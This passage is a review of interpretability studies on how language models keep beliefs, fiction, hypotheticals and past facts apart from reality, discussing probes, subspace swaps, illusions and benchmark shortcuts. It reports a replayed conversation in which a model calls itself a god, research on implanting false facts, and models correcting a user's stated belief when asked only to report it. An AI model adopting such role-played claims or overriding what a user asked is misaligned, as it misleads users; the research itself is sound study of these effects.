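Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative. They suspected that their probe had learned to identify the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally also the factual one. They therefore trained a new probe to identify factual answers both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

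With this stricter probe, they replayed two prewritten conversations as though the model had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but it became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The table below shows how often the model itself answered correctly, in per cent.

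| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not given |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not given | not given | 0 |

The general questions did not reverse, so the conversations had not simply reversed the meaning of the direction, as opposite day had done for the first probe. The correct answers about consciousness are open to dispute, so the researchers included chakras, where the right answers are less ambiguous.

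The margin also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In the chakras conversation, adding a turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin partway back.

Explicit fiction shifted the margin much less than the conversations did. In two further prompts, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied it. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and one about a conscious language model with the same name as the model being tested changed it somewhat more.

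Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play, in which the model adapts its representations to the part it is playing without a deeper change in what it knows or "believes". The rapid swings in the argument support this interpretation, as does the finding that replayed scripts work about as well as the model's own replies.

Contexts can also explain the difference between stories and conversations. A request for a story works as a builder, like "in the painting", so the model can keep what follows apart from reality. The chakras conversation contains no such words, and its claims look like ordinary assertions. However, the model speaks as itself only in the conversations, which could also explain the difference. Researchers could separate the two explanations by presenting the chakras conversation word for word as a scene from a play.

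Gemma 12B showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and Gemma 4B showed little change. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so the researchers could not use it for the main test. They tried only a few conversations, and because they measured the direction after the answer had appeared, they could not show that the direction caused the answers.

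To test causation, they used a different direction, found at the token before the answer. In an empty context, pushing the model along this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "yes" less likely on chakra questions, but after the consciousness conversation it worked much as before. An intervention checked on short prompts can therefore have the opposite effect later in a conversation.

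### Hypotheticals that contradict what the model knows

"If cats were vegetarians" contradicts what a model has learned, while "If things were different, the cup would be green" doesn't. *Counterfactual reasoning: Testing language models' understanding of hypothetical scenarios* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) tested whether premises like the one about cats lead five models, all available by 2022, to predict that families would feed their cats cabbages instead of fish. The table gives the percentage of items in the paper's larger set for which each model preferred the word that fits the hypothetical, here "cabbages".

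| Model | "If cats were vegetarians …" | "Because cats are carnivores …" | "If cats were vegetarians … In reality …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 53.7 | 29.5 | 51.9 |
| GPT-3 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 28.0 |
| BERT | 34.2 | 14.3 | 39.4 |
| RoBERTa | 61.4 | 26.5 | 57.3 |
| MPNet | 66.9 | 15.6 | 58.1 |

All five models chose "cabbages" more often after the hypothetical than after the factual sentence. But the word "vegetarians" could make "cabbages" more likely whatever the rest of the sentence means. The last column tests this explanation with the words "In reality", which refer to the actual world, where cats eat fish. A model that keeps the hypothetical separate should then stop choosing "cabbages". Only GPT-3 changed its preference substantially. On a smaller set of hand-written items, even GPT-3's rate fell only from 68.8 to 56.2 per cent.

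A third experiment removed the learned fact by replacing "cats" with "pets". "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, so people probably feed them fish. "Because the pets are vegetarians" implies that people feed them cabbages. GPT-3 was sensitive to the difference, choosing fish in 47.6 per cent of items after the first sentence and 32.2 per cent after the second. But it chose fish in 73.8 per cent of items when given neither sentence, so mentioning vegetarians made it choose cabbages more often even when the grammar implied that the pets were not vegetarians.

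In every model, the more strongly it preferred the realistic word without the hypothetical, the more strongly it tended to prefer the other word with it. Models thus tended to be better at setting aside facts they knew well. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because models saw well-known facts more often in training, including in hypotheticals. The colour texts avoid the problem of word association, because no colour is especially likely after "if things were different". For the same reason, they can't show whether the router would overcome a strong association or a well-known fact.

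Newer models still have trouble combining a hypothetical with learned facts. To say which currency people in Paris would use if the city were in Japan, a model has to accept the false premise but retrieve the real currency of Japan. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that on two-step questions, models often either ignored the premise and answered from learned facts, or relied on the premise so heavily that they failed to use the learned facts they still needed. Neither different prompts nor fine-tuning reliably solved the problem. *MemoReason* (2026) compares factual and fictitious documents built from the same templates, which keeps the structure and reasoning the same. It also reports lower performance on the fictitious versions. Both studies measure answers, so they don't show where in the model the text and the learned facts conflict.

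Training a model to accept a false fact can also weaken its general ability to tell real things from fictional ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asked models whether named people, places or things were real or fictional. It scored them by the average probability of "real" for real names minus the average for fictional names. With fictional names the researchers had invented, the original model scored 0.938. The average score fell to 0.620 for 25 models that had each been trained on one false fact, but only to 0.842 when the false facts were in the prompt. With well-known fictional names, training lowered the score only from 0.992 to 0.925. The trained models still recognised real things as real, but became more likely to call unfamiliar invented ones real.

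### When the user believes something false

A user's belief can also conflict with a fact the model has learned. The computer scientist James Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The answer is in the conversation, but ChatGPT responds that the claim is a myth, without acknowledging his belief.

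Zou, Suzgun and colleagues studied such cases in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, following a 2024 preprint, *Belief in the Machine*. They gave 24 models 13,000 questions. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the study, reports that when the user wrote "I believe that", models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 per cent for older models. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that", accuracy was only 1.6 per cent lower for false beliefs than for true ones in the newer models and 15.5 per cent lower in the older ones.

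The newer models can separate a belief from a conflicting fact, since they do so for Mary. The difference between their answers about Mary and about the user suggests that much of the failure comes from how models respond to users. They may treat a user's false statement as a request for correction, even when asked only what the user believes. The study measured only the models' answers, so it can't show whether the user's belief was available internally.

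Researchers could test this in an open model by copying the belief router from a question about Mary into one about the user. If the model then reported the user's belief, the earlier failure would have come from selecting reality. If it still corrected the user, the cause would more likely be a later step that decides how to reply.

### Choosing between facts from different years

Facts about the past create a different kind of conflict, because several answers can each have been true at different times. For example, Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) found attention heads that specialise in recalling such time-specific facts. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) then examined how a year in the prompt selects the answer. It tested four models with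 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Each prompt began with five solved examples about other people and years, so the model had to recall the club from training.

They first prevented particular tokens from attending to the year. Blocking the person's name in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer, as did blocking the last token in the middle and later layers. This suggests that the year affects the answer by two routes, one through the name and one directly.

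To examine the first route, Niwa and colleagues copied the vector at the end of the name from a run with one year in the prompt into a run with a different year. The score for the first year's answer rose, the score for the second year's fell, and the scores for other years' answers barely changed. A general marker for the year, estimated from other people and organisations, produced at most about a quarter of this effect. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the subject, as if the vector for "Ronaldo" had become one for "Ronaldo in 2010".

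On the direct route, the last token collects information about the year, and the feed-forward parts of the upper layers turn it into a preference for one answer. Transferring only this information from one run to another produced 37 to 49 per cent of the difference in scores between the two runs, but at most 1 per cent when the researchers also held the feed-forward parts fixed.

To find out whether the routes duplicate each other, the researchers measured how much the score of the right answer gained over a competitor when only the name could attend to the year (G_S), when only the last token could (G_L), and when both could (G_both). If each route makes its own contribution,

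G_S + G_L = G_both.

The sum was within 5 per cent of the combined gain in three models and 7 per cent below it in the fourth. The route through the name accounted for 64 to 75 per cent of the effect for questions about which office someone held, but 20 to 46 per cent for questions about which team someone played for.

The main study's past-tense texts, such as "yesterday the cup was green", state the answer, and a direction for one context works across different objects. Recalling Ronaldo's club relies partly on a change specific to Ronaldo, so a single router for the past is unlikely to explain all of that recall. The direct route is the closer match to such a router because both act at the last token. Researchers could test for overlap by learning a subspace from texts about yesterday's cups and applying it to questions about someone's former team.

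The route through the name also depends on word order. The year came before the name in every prompt. In "Ronaldo's club in 2010 was", the year comes after the name, so the model would have to select the club at a later token.

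## Could simpler explanations account for the findings?

Steele and colleagues explain their results with two parts, a slot that holds a colour and a router that selects whose colour the model gives. Some of these results could instead come from a simple habit such as repeating colours, a mechanism already known under another name, or the method used to find the router. The table lists these rival explanations.

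| Rival explanation | What it predicts | Evidence | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model repeats the last colour | Accuracy depends on clause order | Order matters little in the models that pass the belief tests | No, for those models |
| The model copies the only colour in the text | It fails when there are two colours | Capable models still answer correctly | No, where the texts give two colours |
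| The model recognises a fixed sentence | New wording breaks the effect | Two routers work with new wording, each on one model | Mostly not |
| The router marks clause order | A swap gives the right colour about half the time | It does so every time for belief and reality | No, for belief and reality |
| The router identifies a person or a relation | It follows the name or relation | No direct test | Yes |
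| The router is a lookback pointer | Changing only the attention query changes the answer | No direct test | Yes |
| DAS creates the effect | It also works on untrained models or arbitrary rules | Linear maps reduce the risk | In part |
| The swap uses a dormant pathway | It works through directions the model does not normally use | Removing the router does not settle it | Yes |

### Shortcuts in tests of belief

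Tests of this ability have misled researchers before. Steele and colleagues recall Michal Kosinski's report that GPT models solved standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that the models' performance collapsed after small changes to the stories that would not confuse a person. Natalie Shapira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from stress tests in 2024. Their title compares the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Ullman and Shapira's team both attributed the models' success to shortcuts, cues in the text that happen to lead to the right answer.

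One shortcut is to copy the only colour in the text. To measure its effect, Steele and colleagues gave a 3B model two versions of a question about what one person thinks another believes. The model scored 0.94 when the text mentioned one colour, but 0.28 when it mentioned both the believed colour and the real one. Random guessing between two colours would give 0.50, so the model favoured the real colour. A benchmark with one colour per text would therefore have greatly overstated the model's ability to answer such questions.

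This control doesn't cover every experiment. When a text only states a belief, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", a model can answer a question about Anna by copying the colour. The researchers used such texts to compare asserted beliefs with derived ones. A subspace learned from these texts could be one the model uses to copy a colour, which would also help explain why it works on derived beliefs. The experiments on belief and reality avoid this problem because every text gives both the believed and the real colour.

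The order gap helps detect a model that just repeats the last colour. Such a model would score 0.50 overall, but its order gap would be 1 because it would always be right in one order and always wrong in the other. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came close to this pattern on the second-order stories in which someone moves an object, with a gap of 0.6 to 0.7. If both orders were equally common, its accuracy was roughly 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a gap of only 0.07 on the same stories.

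A model might also recognise a sentence pattern without keeping track of contexts. The painting and belief routers still worked after the researchers changed the verbs, which is evidence against this. The value slot also transferred between belief and reality at 0.89 to 0.92 on Qwen2.5-7B when the solved examples in the prompt used different wording from the test. However, the held-out texts in most experiments recombine the same few objects, names and colours in the same sentences. A subspace that depended on those sentences would also pass these tests, and Steele and colleagues list the small set of templates as a limitation.

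### Entity and order binding under another name

The router could be one of the identifiers that models already use to link a cup to its colour. In the main study, Steele and colleagues give three reasons to think it isn't: the direction that marks a context works for properties other than colour, the model uses different attention heads to write the colours for different contexts, and accuracy does not fall as contexts are added.

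The first reason, that one direction separates a movie from reality for height as well as hair, rules out a direction for colour but not binding, because Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs don't depend on the property either. Transfer between objects is better evidence against binding, because the direction found at "cup" also separates painting from reality at "bowl", whereas an identifier for the cup would differ from one for the bowl. The difference in heads is evidence of how contexts compare with one another, but it is little evidence of how they compare with binding.

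The third reason depends on Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B, because Pythia-2.8b was already at chance and its accuracy had no room to fall. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.95 with one context, 0.93 with two, 0.85 with three and about 0.9 with four. But the researchers don't report how the same models did with one to four objects, and accuracy at binding objects might be just as steady over such a short range.

A more direct test would vary both the order of the clauses and the context in the question. If the model marks only "first clause" and "second clause", the marker for the painting should become the marker for reality when the clauses are swapped. Steele and colleagues list this test among their controls but report no separate result for it.

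For belief, the companion study's swaps largely rule out the possibility that the router carries only a place in the order, such as "first". The donor text states one belief about another object, while the target text gives a belief and a reality in random order. A router that carried only a place in the order would select the believed colour in about half the cases, but it did so in all 90.

The model could still be using an identifier for the believer. The question "Anna thinks the cup is" repeats the name from "Anna believes the cup is blue", so the model could find blue by matching names. In the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found, the character is part of the address. Matching names isn't enough for derived beliefs, because Carol's name never appears in the same sentence as a colour. But the router experiments use asserted beliefs, so they don't rule this out.

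Researchers could remove the cue by naming Anna in both clauses, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality Anna's cup is red." They could also use a text in which Anna thinks the cup is blue and Ben thinks it is green. If a router copied from a donor text about Ben carries his name, the model should answer green. If it carries only "belief", copying it should not favour green over blue.

The router could also be a version of the relation index that Dai and colleagues found in 2026, with "in the painting" as one of the relations. Steele and colleagues leave open whether their router and entity binding are both cases of a more abstract mechanism. If they are, the swap results would still hold, but the router would be a known mechanism applied to contexts.

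### Is the router the pointer in a lookback?

In a lookback, attention matches a pointer in the query with an address in the key. Steele and colleagues suggest that the router may be close to such a pointer. But they swap part of the residual stream, which feeds the attention heads, the feed-forward layers and the final output, so the swap can change the answer without changing where the model attends. They therefore say that identifying the router with the pointer would require an intervention on queries and keys.

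Such a test would change only what an attention head uses to search. If W_Q is the matrix that turns the residual vector h into the head's query, and g is the donor's vector, the new query would be

q′ = W_Q(h + RRᵀ(g − h)),

where R again holds the router's directions. Every other part of the model would still receive the original h.

Suppose the question asks for the cup's real colour and the donor's router comes from a belief. If the router is a pointer, attention should move from "red" to "blue", and the answer should change to "blue". Swapping the matching parts of the keys at the two colour words should have the same effect. Doing both should restore the original answer, as it did when Feng and Steinhardt swapped the identifiers on both people and countries. If the new query has no effect, the router must work in another way. It might help the feed-forward layers choose between colours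 that attention has already fetched.

In their main experiments, Prakash and colleagues don't change queries and keys separately either. They copy residual vectors and infer the match from the model's answers. Their evidence for visibility is that changing both the pointer and the address worked at layers where changing only one did not. Researchers could look for the same pattern with the router before attempting the more precise test.

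Steele and colleagues describe the relationship between the lookback and the router differently in their two preprints. In the main study, they write that the companion shows the two to be stages of one mechanism. In the companion, they make the narrower claim that a lookback supplies the colour when the model has to infer a belief, and they leave open the link between router and pointer. They also write there that an asserted belief needs no lookback. Such a belief doesn't need the visibility lookback, but the model still has to fetch "blue" from an earlier sentence. They describe the colour as reread when the question comes, so both kinds of belief need some form of retrieval.

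### Can DAS find a mechanism that isn't there?

DAS learns which part of the internal state to swap, so it might create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. It uses an alignment map, which translates a network's internal vectors into the variables of a proposed algorithm. This map must be linear and can only rotate or reflect the vectors. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if researchers allow any reversible map, however complicated, they can match any algorithm to any network under fairly weak assumptions.

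The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that every output can be produced from each layer, and that different inputs always produce different internal vectors. Because the vectors differ, a sufficiently complicated map can identify each input from its vector, and the map itself can then compute what the algorithm would do. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

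Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. In their language task, two people find something, one of them gives it away, and the model has to name the other. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched the Pythia models to this algorithm perfectly on test texts, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Pythia-410m began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a complex map gave near-perfect results from the start of training. Linear maps approached perfect results only in the fully trained model.

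This result favours Steele and colleagues, who use linear maps and at most 16 directions. But linear maps don't remove the problem entirely. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a finding from CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating information in models, that DAS produces effects even in an untrained model.

The random floor uses an unlearned direction, so it doesn't measure this risk, which depends on how much DAS can learn to do in a network that has no such mechanism. One suitable baseline would apply DAS to the same model with random weights. Another would train DAS on an arbitrary rule, such as giving the believed colour after a donor text about a hat and the real colour after one about a bowl. If DAS learned that rule just as easily, its success on belief would be little evidence of such a mechanism. Neither preprint reports a baseline of this kind.

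Steele and colleagues also argue that a mere fit would not produce the pattern they found, in which some subspaces transfer and others dissociate. Transfer is the better evidence, because DAS trained the belief subspace only on questions about belief, yet the subspace also controlled answers about reality. The dissociation between routers is less informative, because two unrelated fits would probably also fail at each other's tasks. The colour-mismatch controls matter because transfer has a simpler explanation if the subspace only carries a colour.

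### Dormant pathways

A linear swap can also produce the intended answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their toy example, which Tanyel and Ayvaz reanalyse, is a network that stores its input x as three numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second number plus the third, so the network returns x. The first number is disconnected because the output ignores it, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

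Suppose the target's input is 1 and the donor's is 3, and we swap along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2.

1. The difference between the two internal states is (2, 0, 2).
2. The part of this difference along v is (1, 1, 0).
3. Adding it to the target's state gives (1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

The network now gives the donor's answer, although the number that normally carries the answer hasn't changed. The swap activated the dormant number through a difference in the disconnected one.

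Makelov and colleagues argue that a successful subspace swap needs to be backed by further evidence that the model uses that subspace. They also consider the residual stream, where Steele and colleagues make their swaps, less prone to illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, point out that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how those subspaces were trained and evaluated.

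Steele and colleagues' main defence is that removing the router from an ordinary run destroys the corresponding answers. But the toy network also loses its answer when v is removed. Removing v from the state (1, 0, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. This happens even though v doesn't include the number that normally carries the answer, because the removal also moves the dormant number away from 0. Random directions are unlikely to combine the two parts so effectively, so a comparison with random subspaces wouldn't reveal the problem.

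The removal experiment is still useful evidence, because the model switches to the other context's colour instead of giving arbitrary answers. However, it doesn't show that the model normally uses the router. In the toy network, we can detect this problem because the second number takes a value that no input could produce. Researchers could likewise check whether vectors still resemble those from real texts after a swap or removal. Where swaps disrupted correct answers on Qwen models, Steele and colleagues already attribute the disruption to slightly unusual vectors.

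### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare a learned swap (DAS) with a full swap, which copies the donor's whole vector at the same token and layer. The full swap involves no learning, so it shows what the information at that place does in the network. They found that DAS often has a larger effect, even though it copies only part of the same vector.

Their explanation starts from an approximation that holds for small changes. Let Δ be the difference between the donor's vector and the target's, and let w be the direction in which the answer is most sensitive. Swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes the answer by about

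(w · d)(d · Δ),

while the full swap changes it by about w · Δ. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the full swap has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of about 1.21. The perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21, and leaving it out makes the result larger. A training objective that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions, whether or not they isolate the information better.

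In six models with up to about 1 billion parameters, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the full swap at 16,489 of 18,221 places. It also had an effect, usually a small one, at 4,300 places where the full swap had no significant positive effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the full swap instead of making the donor's answer as likely as possible, most of the excess disappeared.

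Their 90 tasks cover topics such as grammar, sentiment and facts about cities. The same concern applies to the routers, because Steele and colleagues trained DAS to maximise the probability of the colour from the donor's context. They report no full-swap baseline in either preprint. They mention that hand-made swaps at a single token failed and attribute this to unusual vectors and copying from nearby words, but they give no figures.

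Swapping the whole vector is harder to interpret here because it also copies information about the donor's object and colour. But it can work. Prakash and colleagues copied the whole vector at the final token, without learning a subspace, and the model answered with the other drink in its own story.

The equivalent test for the router would use a donor text in which Ben believes a hat is green. Researchers would copy the whole vector at the end of the question, one layer at a time, into a text where the cup is red and Anna believes it is blue. If the model answers "blue" after the copy at some layers, the vector must contain the choice of context, regardless of what DAS can learn. That would answer much of the criticism of learned subspaces. If the answer is always red or green, the case for the router would be weaker.

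Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that 58 per cent of the excess effect disappeared when they kept all later attention weights as they were before the swap, so much of the excess runs through attention. This suggests another explanation for the value slot, if the swaps in that experiment were at the colour words. A learned swap might make the end of the question attend more to the altered word, whichever context the question names. The new colour would then appear in answers about both belief and reality, and the slot would seem to have no context marker. Repeating the slot experiment with attention held fixed would test this.

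### Template sentences, small models and one research group

Both studies use short texts that mark each context explicitly. Ordinary writing often marks contexts less clearly. A novel can move from narration into a character's thoughts without a phrase like "she believed", and a newspaper can attribute a claim once and then continue describing it for several paragraphs. The model then has to identify where the context ends as well as which colour belongs to it. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested natural text.

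They also report that GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini-2.5 answered every question correctly in a test of contexts and rules. Larger models can therefore do the task, but they may not use the same mechanism. Researchers could test the mechanism in much larger open models, since Prakash and colleagues ran swap experiments on one with 405 billion parameters through a remote research service.

The same three researchers wrote both preprints and deliberately divided the argument between them. The main study relies on the companion for the separation of slot and router, and the companion refers to the main study for other contexts, so a fault in their shared methods could affect both. Repeating a test on Qwen, Pythia and Falcon3 shows whether the result depends on the model, but not whether it depends on the researchers' code, prompts or choice of layer. A replication by another group could show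 this. Steele and colleagues have released the code for building and checking the Mental Spaces Corpus.

Other groups have found evidence for parts of the account. Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks, and Wang and colleagues reported separate attention heads for belief and fact. Steele and colleagues also cite Bortoletto and colleagues, who used probes to find representations matching reality in the earliest layers and a character's beliefs in intermediate layers. This is consistent with the model first storing values and later selecting among them, but the probes don't separate the two steps. None of these experiments tests whether beliefs share a router with paintings, hypotheticals or the past.
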